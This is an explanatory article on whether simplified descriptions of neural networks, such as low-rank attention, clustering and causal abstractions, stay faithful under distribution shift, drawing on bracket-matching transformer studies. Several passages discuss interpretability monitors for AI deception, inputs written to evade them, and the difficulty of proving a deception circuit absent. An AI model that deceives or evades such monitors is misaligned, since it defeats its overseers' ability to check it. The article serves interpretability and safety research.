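# When coarse-grained descriptions of neural networks predict behavior under distribution shift

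## What it means for a simplified description to predict a network

A coarse-grained description of a neural network keeps a few summary variables and drops the rest. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, write such descriptions because people can learn very little from the complete account, which consists of billions of numbers and the arithmetic that combines them. The simplified description may be a few directions, a circuit (a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behavior), a list of features or a short algorithm. Climate modelers, engineers and chemists simplify their systems in similar ways.

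In all these fields, people build and check a simplification on one collection of cases, then rely on it for others. A difference between the two collections is called a distribution shift. Accuracy on the old cases does not guarantee accuracy on the new ones. For example, simplified versions of small transformers, the architecture behind language models, have matched the originals' behavior on familiar data but diverged from it on unfamiliar data. For AI safety, the new cases are often the ones that matter, because nobody can test a system in advance on everything its users will ask of it.

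### Networks, activations and interventions

A neural network is a function built from layers. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough, and the weights are then fixed.

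A layer's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, the activations form a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of the neurons. Position along a direction may track something a person would recognize, such as whether a sentence is in French. Much interpretability work assumes that networks store information this way, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that some concepts do not fit this hypothesis.

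An intervention overwrites some of the activations during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Reading activations shows only what information is present, so researchers overwrite them to find out what the network uses. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over those who study weather, brains or economies, because they can measure and change every small part of their system with perfect precision.

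The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as any difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the test data. It distinguishes covariate shift, where only the inputs change, from label shift, where the frequency of each label changes, and concept shift, where the label that belongs to a given input changes. A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), undergoes covariate shift. Language models undergo it too, because what people type changes over time and differs between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports an attempt to measure that drift with 81 models trained on 4.68 million prompts.

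A description of a network has to match the network's output, even when that output is wrong. A network with fixed weights treats a given input the same way whatever distribution it came from, so a shift matters to the description only by changing how often each input appears. A description that fails after a shift was therefore already wrong about some inputs, but the old data contained too few of them for anyone to notice.

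### The prediction problem

Write f for the network and x for an input. A description has two parts: a map φ, which turns the input, or the network's activations on it, into a few coarse variables, and a coarse model g, which turns those variables into a predicted output. Given some measure of distance between outputs, the error at one input is

d(x) = distance between g(φ(x)) and f(x),

and the average error under a distribution P is

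E(P) = average of d(x) over inputs x drawn from P.

When the input distribution shifts from P to Q, the functions f, φ and g stay the same, and so does the error at each input. Only the weight on each input changes. A claim such as "this circuit is 95% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution. The problem is to infer something about E(Q) from E(P), or from other knowledge of f and g.

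Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. A faithful description of a bad translator predicts bad translations, and if the translator gets worse on legal documents, the description should predict that too. If the map φ reads activations, someone has to run the network on x before using the description, so it can explain or flag an output but cannot predict it ahead of the run.

In this set-up, g does not have to resemble the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, grants that explanations drawn from behavior alone can be valuable if they let people extrapolate to cases held back from the analysis. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar standard to AI research in general. They argue that confidence in a theory should come from its correct predictions about data nobody has yet seen, and complain that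 the field mostly describes models after the fact.

### A variable that did not matter until it did

Suppose a network's output is a + 2b, where a and b are independent internal quantities that average zero. On the old inputs, a has a variance of 100 and b has a variance of 0.01, so 2b contributes 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 to an output variance of 100.04. Describing the output as just a leaves 0.04% of the variance unexplained, which is excellent by most standards.

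On new inputs the variance of b rises to 25. The term 2b then contributes 100 of the output's total variance of 200, so the same description leaves half of the variance unexplained. The network has not changed, and one unit of b still moves the output by two units.

Only some interventions could have revealed this beforehand. One common test replaces a component's activation with its value on another input from the data. Swapping one old value of b for another typically changes the output by about 0.3, which is small compared with the output's standard deviation of 10, so b seems irrelevant. Setting b to 5 changes the output by 10, but the researcher has to think of trying a value that never appeared in the old data.

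A version of this problem arises when language models represent text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines variables missing from a model's numerical representation of a passage. Standard corrections for distribution shift adjust only for the variables that the representation captures, so a shift in the others can bias both the model's training and its evaluation.

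A description that omits nothing can also be wrong if it mislabels a variable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" must take a gender. In its toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that pushes the output towards the masculine form could be a "doctor" neuron, which would suggest a biased model, or a "male" neuron, which would not. Both readings fit every training input, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them, but a single sentence about a female doctor might.

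### Closure

Dropping b failed because the remaining variable was not enough to determine the output. Theorists of complex systems call the missing property closure, which means that the summary variables are enough to predict their own future, or the output, without the dropped details. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer that executes c = a + b, where the value of c depends only on the values of a and b, not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. It then defines three senses in which a coarse process Z, computed from a detailed process X, can be self-contained in this way.

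Z is informationally closed when its past carries as much information about its future as the past of X does, so knowing the details of X would not improve predictions of Z.

To determine whether a coarse-grained description Z is causally closed, we can group the possible pasts of the detailed system by the forecast they give for Z, then group the possible pasts of Z alone in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings correspond one to one, because every detail that makes a difference to Z is then visible at the coarse level.

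For any process, we can build the smallest machine that predicts it optimally, with one state for each group of pasts that lead to the same forecast. Z is computationally closed when we can get its machine by merging states of X's machine.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when Z is computed from the current state of X. Computational closure does not imply the other two. This matters for distribution shift because computational closure can fail when the system leaves its stationary distribution (the long-run mix of states it settles into), whereas informational and causal closure cannot fail for that reason.

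Suppose a system moves among three states, A1, A2 and B, and the coarse description records only "A" or "B". At each step, the system moves to B with probability 0.1 from A1 and 0.3 from A2. Suppose also that arrivals from B land in A1 and A2 equally often, and that movement within A keeps the remaining runs evenly split between the two. Then 20% of the runs in A leave at each step, however long they have been there, and the coarse rule "leave A with probability 0.2" works in the long run. But if every run starts in A2, 30% move to B on the first step, so the rule is wrong even though the transition probabilities haven't changed. If A1 and A2 each led to B with probability 0.2, the rule would hold from any starting point.

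Most networks that interpretability researchers study pass information from layer to layer towards an output, so closure requires only that any two inputs with the same coarse values give the same output. If that holds for every possible input, and g gives the right output for each coarse value, the description stays accurate under any shift. If it holds only approximately, and only because the dropped variables had little effect on the output for the old inputs, a shift can make the description fail, as with the rule for leaving A.

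A closed description is useful only if its coarse variables are also relevant to the behavior that somebody cares about. Rosas and colleagues note that even pure noise is informationally closed, since the details do not help to predict it.

### Causal abstraction

For networks, the matching idea is causal abstraction, which asks for agreement under intervention as well as in ordinary running. Geiger and colleagues call a high-level causal model H an abstraction of a network L when a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, satisfy

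τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i in an agreed set. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

One example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four of its neurons correspond to the first result and four others to the second. The network answers False on pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, where only the first pair matches, and on square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, where only the second does. We can then run the network on the first input but overwrite the four neurons for the second pair with their values from the second input. The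 algorithm predicts True, because both results are now "match", and the network does output True.

This operation is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With three shapes in four positions there are only 81 inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could check all of them, with every allowed swap, in code. Changing how often each of these inputs occurs cannot make the description less accurate. But the description does not cover inputs with a fourth shape, because the map assigns that shape no value.

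A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so in practice the test uses a sample and the match is approximate. Under the definition of approximate abstraction, the result depends on the analyst's choice of a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic such as the average. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers, while the coarse one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. When the detailed sum is also rounded down for comparison, the results differ by 10 if the last digits add up to ten or more, and otherwise agree. They differ for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely. But the error is always zero if every new number ends in a digit from 0 to 4, and always 10 if every one ends in a digit from 5 to 9.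 An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the maximum error instead. Over all pairs this is 10, so no shift in the digits can produce a larger error.

An abstraction can also be required to hold over a limited range of distributions, rather than just one or all of them. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, rank abstractions by the environments in which they must hold, where an environment is the distribution of the outside influences on the system. Earlier methods for learning abstractions assume a single fixed environment. Their method keeps the worst error small across all environments within a chosen distance of the observed one, which protects against moderate shifts but not against shifts beyond that distance.

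The map also needs limits. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. These models cannot do the task, but the maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Since an untrained network can achieve such a match, the same match in a trained network is no evidence about what that network will do next. Restricting the map to linear functions removes this problem but assumes that the network stores its information linearly.

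### From old inputs to new ones

Suppose that the average error on the old inputs is all anyone knows. How bad can the average on the new inputs be? Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, begin from an identity that answers this: the new error is the old error with each input reweighted by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which the shift has made that input more or less likely. If no ratio exceeds r, then

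E(Q) = sum of Q(x) · d(x)
= sum of P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · d(x)
≤ r · sum of P(x) · d(x) = r · E(P).

The second line multiplies and divides by P(x), which is valid only if P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is. The third line replaces every ratio with the largest one, which cannot lower the total because errors are never negative. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses the same argument to show that a shift multiplies a classifier's error by at most this factor.

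If a description is wrong on 0.1% of old inputs, and no input becomes more than 100 times as likely, the description is wrong on at most 10% of new inputs. The error rate reaches 10% when all the inputs the description gets wrong become 100 times as likely, which is the kind of shift an adversary looking for failures would produce.

There is no bound for inputs absent from the old data. The ratio is infinite there, and the description could be right or wrong on all of them without affecting E(P). The a + 2b network comes close to this case. If b is normally distributed, b = 5 is one standard deviation from the mean after the shift but was fifty standard deviations from it before, so the density ratio there is above 10^500. If the variance of b instead falls from 25 to 0.01, the ratio never exceeds 50. The bound then allows a fiftyfold increase in error, although the error actually shrinks.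 The bound is general but often very loose because it depends only on how the inputs shifted, not on the network.

It is also hard to apply because it requires knowing r. Lee and Ma warn that methods that use an estimated ratio perform poorly unless the estimate is very good, and a good estimate is difficult to get for something as varied as text. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a way around this problem for classifiers by testing samples of old and new inputs and certifying low error only if they pass. The test must accept with high probability when the input distributions are the same, but it may decline to certify when they differ.

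An error bound that holds at every input in a set is much more robust than an average error. If d(x) is at most 0.1 throughout the set, the average is at most 0.1 under any distribution on that set, regardless of r. For some physical systems, engineers can compute a similar bound for each input from the residual, which is the amount by which the simplified solution fails to satisfy the full equations.

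### Four claims that a description may have to support

How much error a description can tolerate, and on which inputs, depends on the safety claim that rests on it.

A forecast of behavior is a claim about what the network will do on some range of new inputs, made before anyone runs it on them. A low average error on those inputs is enough if individual mistakes do little harm, but it is little help when a single failure could be disastrous, because a rare failure barely changes the average. Lee and colleagues hope for more modest forecasts, in which analyzing the network's internals on familiar inputs suggests which unfamiliar ones will cause trouble, and testers then try them.

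A monitor checks the network as it runs and raises an alarm when it detects some property, such as an intention to deceive. It can ignore nearly everything the network computes and need not predict the output. But its rates of missed cases and false alarms must be tolerable on the inputs it receives in actual use, some of which people may have written to evade it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it may also be hard to distinguish a feature that recognizes deception in a text from a mechanism that makes the model deceive.

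To claim that a mechanism is absent is to claim that nothing in the network would produce a certain behavior on any input. The part of the network that a simplified description leaves out matters most for this claim, because a mechanism that was barely active on the original inputs would appear there as only a fraction of a percent of unexplained variance. "Enumerative safety" is the goal of using interpretability to show that a model will remain safe in deployment, even on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this goal exciting but "likely unachievable with current techniques". Neel Nanda gives the basic reason in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Researchers can gather evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but if they search for a deception circuit and find none, they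 still don't know whether they missed one.

A proven limit on error is a theorem that a simplified description's predictions differ from the network's behavior by less than some number, either at every input in a stated set or on average over a stated distribution. A limit for every input still holds under any shift that keeps inputs within the set, while a limit on the average extends to inputs from a new distribution only with a further argument, such as the density-ratio bound. Both kinds limit only the difference between the description and the network, so concluding that the network is safe also requires showing that the behavior the description predicts is safe.

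## Transformers trained to match brackets

The a + 2b network is imaginary, but trained networks can also depend on quantities that barely vary on familiar inputs. Bracket matching is convenient for studying this because every input has an exact right answer and researchers can generate new inputs that differ from the training data in a known way.

Two experiments with brackets support opposite conclusions about whether coarse-grained descriptions predict behavior under distribution shift. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) replaced one part of a small transformer with a simpler version. This hardly changed the network's predictions on one set of familiar strings, but it changed many of its predictions on other strings. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) looked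 for a single pattern inside 270 small transformers. If a network showed the pattern on familiar strings, the researchers could usually predict what it would do with a new type of string, even though the pattern sometimes worked against the predicted behavior.

### How a transformer finds the bracket to close

In a correctly nested string such as `( { } ( ) )`, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The networks read a string from left to right and predict the next symbol. The test covered only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets, where the network has to use the earlier bracket to predict which of the 20 types is correct.

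Each layer has one attention head, the component that moves information between positions. At every position, the head computes a query and a key, each a list of 32 numbers in these networks. It scores each earlier position by multiplying the current query by that position's key, number by number, and adding the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head passes on a weighted average of the information at the earlier positions.

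A known algorithm solves the task with two such layers. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `( { }` the depth is back to 1, and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round. Friedman and colleagues plotted the trained networks' keys and queries in a few dimensions, and the plots were consistent with this algorithm. They then tested whether three simplified versions of the second layer's head were accurate enough to stand in for the original.

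For the first simplification, they collected the head's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds perpendicular directions v1, v2, ..., v32, in an order that makes the first few account for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length. The score between a query q and a key k is then a sum of 32 terms:

score = (q · v1)(k · v1) + (q · v2)(k · v2) + ... + (q · v32)(k · v32).

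Keeping four dimensions means computing the score from the first four terms and ignoring the other 28. The rest of the network runs as before.

The second simplification, clustering, separately sorts the keys and the queries into a fixed number of groups of similar vectors, then replaces each vector with its group's average. The head then works like a lookup table in which queries from one group attend to keys from another. The third simplification, one-hot attention, puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. It requires no data because it changes only the rule that turns scores into weights.

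Friedman and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the simplified attention weights are from the original ones and is zero when they are identical. The second is the share of cases in which the simplified and original networks make the same final prediction.

The test sets differed mainly in structure, the sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `( { } )` and `{ ( ) }` have the same structure. One set contained 20,000 new strings that used only structures from the training data. Two more sets used new structures, one in strings of up to 32 symbols and the other in longer strings. The last set contained strings nested more deeply than any in training.

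### Four dimensions and one-hot attention

The simplified network, which kept four of the 32 dimensions, made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases with familiar structures. On new structures, the original still closed brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Agreement also fell on the deeper strings, where the original's accuracy was about 75%. Simplifying by clustering led to similar gaps. Judging the original by these simplified versions would have led readers to underestimate how well it generalized.

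The result on new structures is not strictly evidence about distribution shift. Long structures almost never repeat by chance, so the strings with familiar structures are all short, with at most 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new structures. The four-dimensional description was therefore already inaccurate on ordinary data, but a test on short, familiar strings did not reveal this. The deeper strings, however, do come from outside the training distribution.

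One-hot attention agreed closely with the original on every set except the deep strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the largest weight but spread enough weight over other positions to get the answer wrong. One-hot attention removes that spread, so it overstates how well the network generalizes, while the four-dimensional version understates it. Since one-hot attention uses no data, the choice of data cannot explain the mismatch. Its close agreement with the original on new structures did not carry over to deeper strings.

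One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. When a low-dimensional version of the network picked the wrong bracket, that bracket's depth usually differed from the correct one's by an even number. This suggests that the low-dimensional versions preserve parity, and that the missing dimensions help encode the exact depth.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a bracket scores 10 points for having the right parity, and weaker directions add 2 points if its depth is exactly right. At depth 3, open brackets at depths 1 and 3 score 10 and 12. Softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so the right bracket receives e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as the wrong one. If we drop the weaker directions, the two brackets tie. In strings with only two levels, parity alone identifies the right depth, so nobody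 would notice the omission.

Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original network may use additional directions to represent greater depths. A decomposition fitted to shallower strings would drop those directions.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions, with brackets nested at most three deep. They then reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original network had predicted correctly.

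Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. This is better evidence about distribution shift than the strings with new structures, because the inputs clearly come from a different source. However, deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, possibly because code written by people, unlike random bracket strings, has other features in the context that help predict which bracket comes next.

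The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often guess from the characters just before them. It was larger for closing brackets, and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out for these repeated names, because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unseen languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever came next. To copy an unfamiliar name correctly, it has to pick out one position among many similar ones, which seems to require the dimensions that the simplification removed.

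In a third task, transformers learned to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, and Friedman and colleagues simplified the trained models in the same way. They found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training. Earlier work suggests that the network represents the familiar verb much like the other verbs, so a simplification fitted to the training data already covers it.

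### Why low-variance directions matter

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The simpler is that they fitted the directions and clusters to the wrong data. Adding deeper strings to that data would probably help, especially with clustering, which has no group for depths missing from the data. But this requires knowing in advance which new inputs will matter.

The other explanation would hold even if the sample contained everything relevant. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much variance they explain rather than by their usefulness, and a network may represent an important feature so weakly that it explains little variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output several features of their input, one hard to compute (whether a sum is odd or even)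 and the others easy. The easy features always occupied at least the first two principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into lower-ranked components, although the network still had to compute it. Removing the top components damaged the easy features first.

Low-variance directions can matter even without distribution shift. In the language model GPT-2, one or two directions hold most of the variance in the final layer's activations. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that keeping only 32 directions, which retain 99% of that variance, raises the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 29.3 to 269. The researchers also moved activations by a fixed amount in various directions. This changed the output by 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance and by 0.56 for eight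 random directions.

GPT-2's low-variance directions are therefore like b in the a + 2b network. They vary little, but the output depends on them. Singular value decomposition makes the problem easy to see, but sparse dictionaries also lose any part of an activation that their learned features cannot represent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem" and asks whether researchers who find no deception circuit in a simplified stand-in can conclude that the original is safe. The results from the bracket networks suggest that they cannot, at least if their only evidence for the stand-in is that it closely matches the original on familiar inputs. The four-dimensional version lacked a working part of the original, and its near-perfect score on familiar structures did not reveal this.

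### Two rules that fit the same data

Li and colleagues also used brackets, but only round ones, and trained each network to label a string True or False. The training data fit two rules equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

- Equal-Count labels the string True if o(n) = c(n), so only the totals matter.
- Nested also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

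Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could reach perfect accuracy with either one. The 1,000 test strings satisfied Equal-Count but not Nested. Such strings could not appear in the training data, so no density-ratio bound covers them.

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, 15 for each of 18 combinations of layer count, head count and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. The networks had one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. Networks with the same combination differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

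The networks behaved very differently on the test strings. Li and colleagues define accuracy on these strings by the Nested rule, so a network that always answers False scores 100% and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, including three that scored 100%. Many others came close to following one rule or the other. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could change a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

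Some networks followed neither rule on the test strings. A third cluster, all one-layer networks trained without weight decay, answered True whenever the first symbol was an opening bracket, a heuristic Li and colleagues call First-Symbol. The table shows how the three rules label some short strings.

| String | In the training data? | Equal-Count | Nested | First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( ( ) )` | Yes | True | True | True |
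| `( ( ( )` | Yes | False | False | True |
| `) ) ( )` | Yes | False | False | False |
| `( ) ) (` | No | True | False | True |
| `) ( ( )` | No | True | False | False |

These networks cannot have used First-Symbol on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of those that should be False. Yet 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay used it when the strings changed. Other one-layer networks often seemed to pass through a similar phase during training. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the heuristic belongs to a circuit left over from early training, which the finished network suppresses on familiar strings but not on new ones. If they are right, a mechanism with no detectable effect on familiar behavior took over under a shift, and this possibility makes it hard to claim that a mechanism is absent.

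### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues examined each network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would use. The network gives its answer at a special symbol after the end of the string, so they recorded how much weight each head put on every bracket when attending from that symbol.

A bracket violates the Nested rule if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `( ) ) ( ) (`, the running depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and 0, so the third and fifth symbols are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if all the violations and all the other symbols fall on opposite sides of some threshold. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

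Hierarchical heads come in two main kinds. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise put more weight on non-violations. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching kind, 9% had only the violation-detecting kind and 8% had both.

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the Nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to answer False, as Nested requires, on more than half of the test strings. Of all the deeper networks that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head. These figures imply that about 71% of the deeper networks passed the halfway mark, compared with 96% of those with a hierarchical head and about 46% of those without one.

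The misses are not surprising, because transformers can solve bracket tasks almost perfectly with many different attention patterns, some of which have no obvious meaning (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023). A recognizable pattern can therefore be good evidence that a model follows a rule, even though a model can follow the rule without showing that pattern.

Li and colleagues also compared predictions based on the heads with predictions based only on a network's depth, width and weight decay. They scored each method by how often it ranked a Nested network above one that was not, where 0.5 is chance. When networks with the same settings appeared in both the fitting and test data, predictions from the settings scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. When the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the fitting data, predictions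 from the settings fell to 0.54, while those from the heads still scored 0.73.

### When a predictive head gets in the way

An obvious interpretation is that hierarchical heads implement the Nested rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Researchers call this an ablation because it removes the component's contribution.

In networks with violation-detecting heads, ablation made the answers on test strings less consistent with Nested, as one would expect if the heads help to implement the rule, but in networks with sign-matching heads it made them more consistent. Sign-matching heads were just as strongly associated with Nested, but their attention seems to have hindered it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, or flattening one head at a time, led to the same conclusion.

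This contrast appears only when Li and colleagues classify heads by what they do on the new strings. When they classified heads in the same networks by behavior on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster could observe, ablation tended to reduce agreement with Nested for both varieties. Part of the reason may be that heads can change roles. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still make the network less likely to follow it, but not that the heads used for the forecast mostly had this effect.

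The ablations also show that testing on familiar data can hide a component's importance. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.5% in the first version of the paper and 0.6% in the revised version. The effect on the new strings was often large, and the correlation between the two effects across networks was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. In their view, an ablation that changes nothing is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

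A second experiment supports the forecast but not the surprising result about causes. Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that follows the sentence's structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules give the same answer on the training sentences. The researchers looked for a head that puts more than a fifth of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the structural rule on new sentences, compared with about two thirds of all the networks, so the head is a weaker predictor here than in the bracket task.

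Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues call the bracket result "a proof of existence" rather than a general finding.

### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues use these results to argue for a different, instrumentalist standard of success in interpretability. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict what people will observe, and that it can do so whether or not its entities, such as quarks, really exist. Realists hold that the entities in a good theory do exist. On the instrumentalist view, hierarchical attention belongs in a useful description of a network if it lets people infer what the network will do with new inputs, even if the network does not compute its answer that way.

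Li and colleagues also argue that causal experiments are less decisive than they appear. The result of an ablation often fits several explanations, and distinguishing them takes further, more precise experiments. Other sciences learn a great deal from correlations, such as the link between red hair and differences in how people respond to painkillers. Interventions can also have side effects. For example, editing a gene can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumors, so biologists may unintentionally select cells in which p53 is defective. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect fewer side effects in neural networks, whose components also interact in complicated ways.

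*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the realist side. It defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what is really inside the model. By that definition, a pattern that only accompanies a rule is at best a clue to an explanation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the causal case by distinguishing three levels of evidence. Observation shows that two things occur together. Intervention shows that changing one changes the other, on average, over the inputs tested. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the network had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. For example, if researchers can tell from a layer's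 activations whether a model will refuse a request, they cannot conclude that the layer causes refusals. Even if overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, the effect might not carry over to new prompts written to get around the model's safeguards.

Against a purely pragmatic view, they argue that a successful prediction on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at them or weighing them never will. Li and colleagues' training data have the same limitation, because only a different kind of string could separate Equal-Count from Nested.

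This reply also applies to the hierarchical heads. They predict the Nested rule because, in these networks, training tended to produce both together. Li and colleagues do not know why training produced sign-matching heads, and suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule or may malfunction on new strings. If a different way of training produced the heads without the rule, or the rule without the heads, the forecast would fail, and no one could foresee this from the correlation alone. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings may be a mild example. Knowing what connects the heads to the rule would help people judge which networks the forecast applies to.

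But causal evidence also has to carry over to new inputs. The effects of ablations on familiar strings poorly predicted their effects on new ones, and Joshi and colleagues agree that an intervention supports claims only about the conditions tested. Features with a causal role can still be better predictors than features without one, as Huang and colleagues found for a language model's errors in work cited by Li and colleagues.

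Much of the disagreement is about which question a description should answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers first state which questions the explanation must answer and how much weight each gets, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. A researcher would ask about outputs on new inputs to forecast behavior, and about interventions to repair a network. Once those choices are fixed, which explanation answers best is a matter of fact. On this view, the sign-matching heads are good evidence for predicting behavior but a bad place to look for the mechanism.

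The same paper warns that several incompatible explanations may answer the chosen questions equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many such explanations for single behaviors, all consistent with the network's internal states as well as its outputs. These explanations can disagree after a shift, as Equal-Count and Nested do, which is a problem even for an instrumentalist, who might otherwise accept any explanation that predicts well.

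Biderman and colleagues propose a test that both sides could accept, in which researchers change the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts give a different answer, then check whether the explanation still predicts the behavior. Li and colleagues tested the two bracket rules this way, and Friedman and colleagues used deeper strings to test the simplified attention heads, which failed. An explanation that passes deserves some trust for that type of shift, even if no one has shown that it describes a cause.

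### From small models to large ones

The networks in both experiments are tiny. Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew the candidate rules before they began. Nobody has a comparable list of the rules a large language model might follow when given an unfamiliar request.

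Friedman and colleagues needed only a few networks to show that a description can look almost perfect in one test and fail in another. Their experiments cannot show how often this happens in large models. They also simplified only one attention head at a time, and they warn that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger discrepancies.

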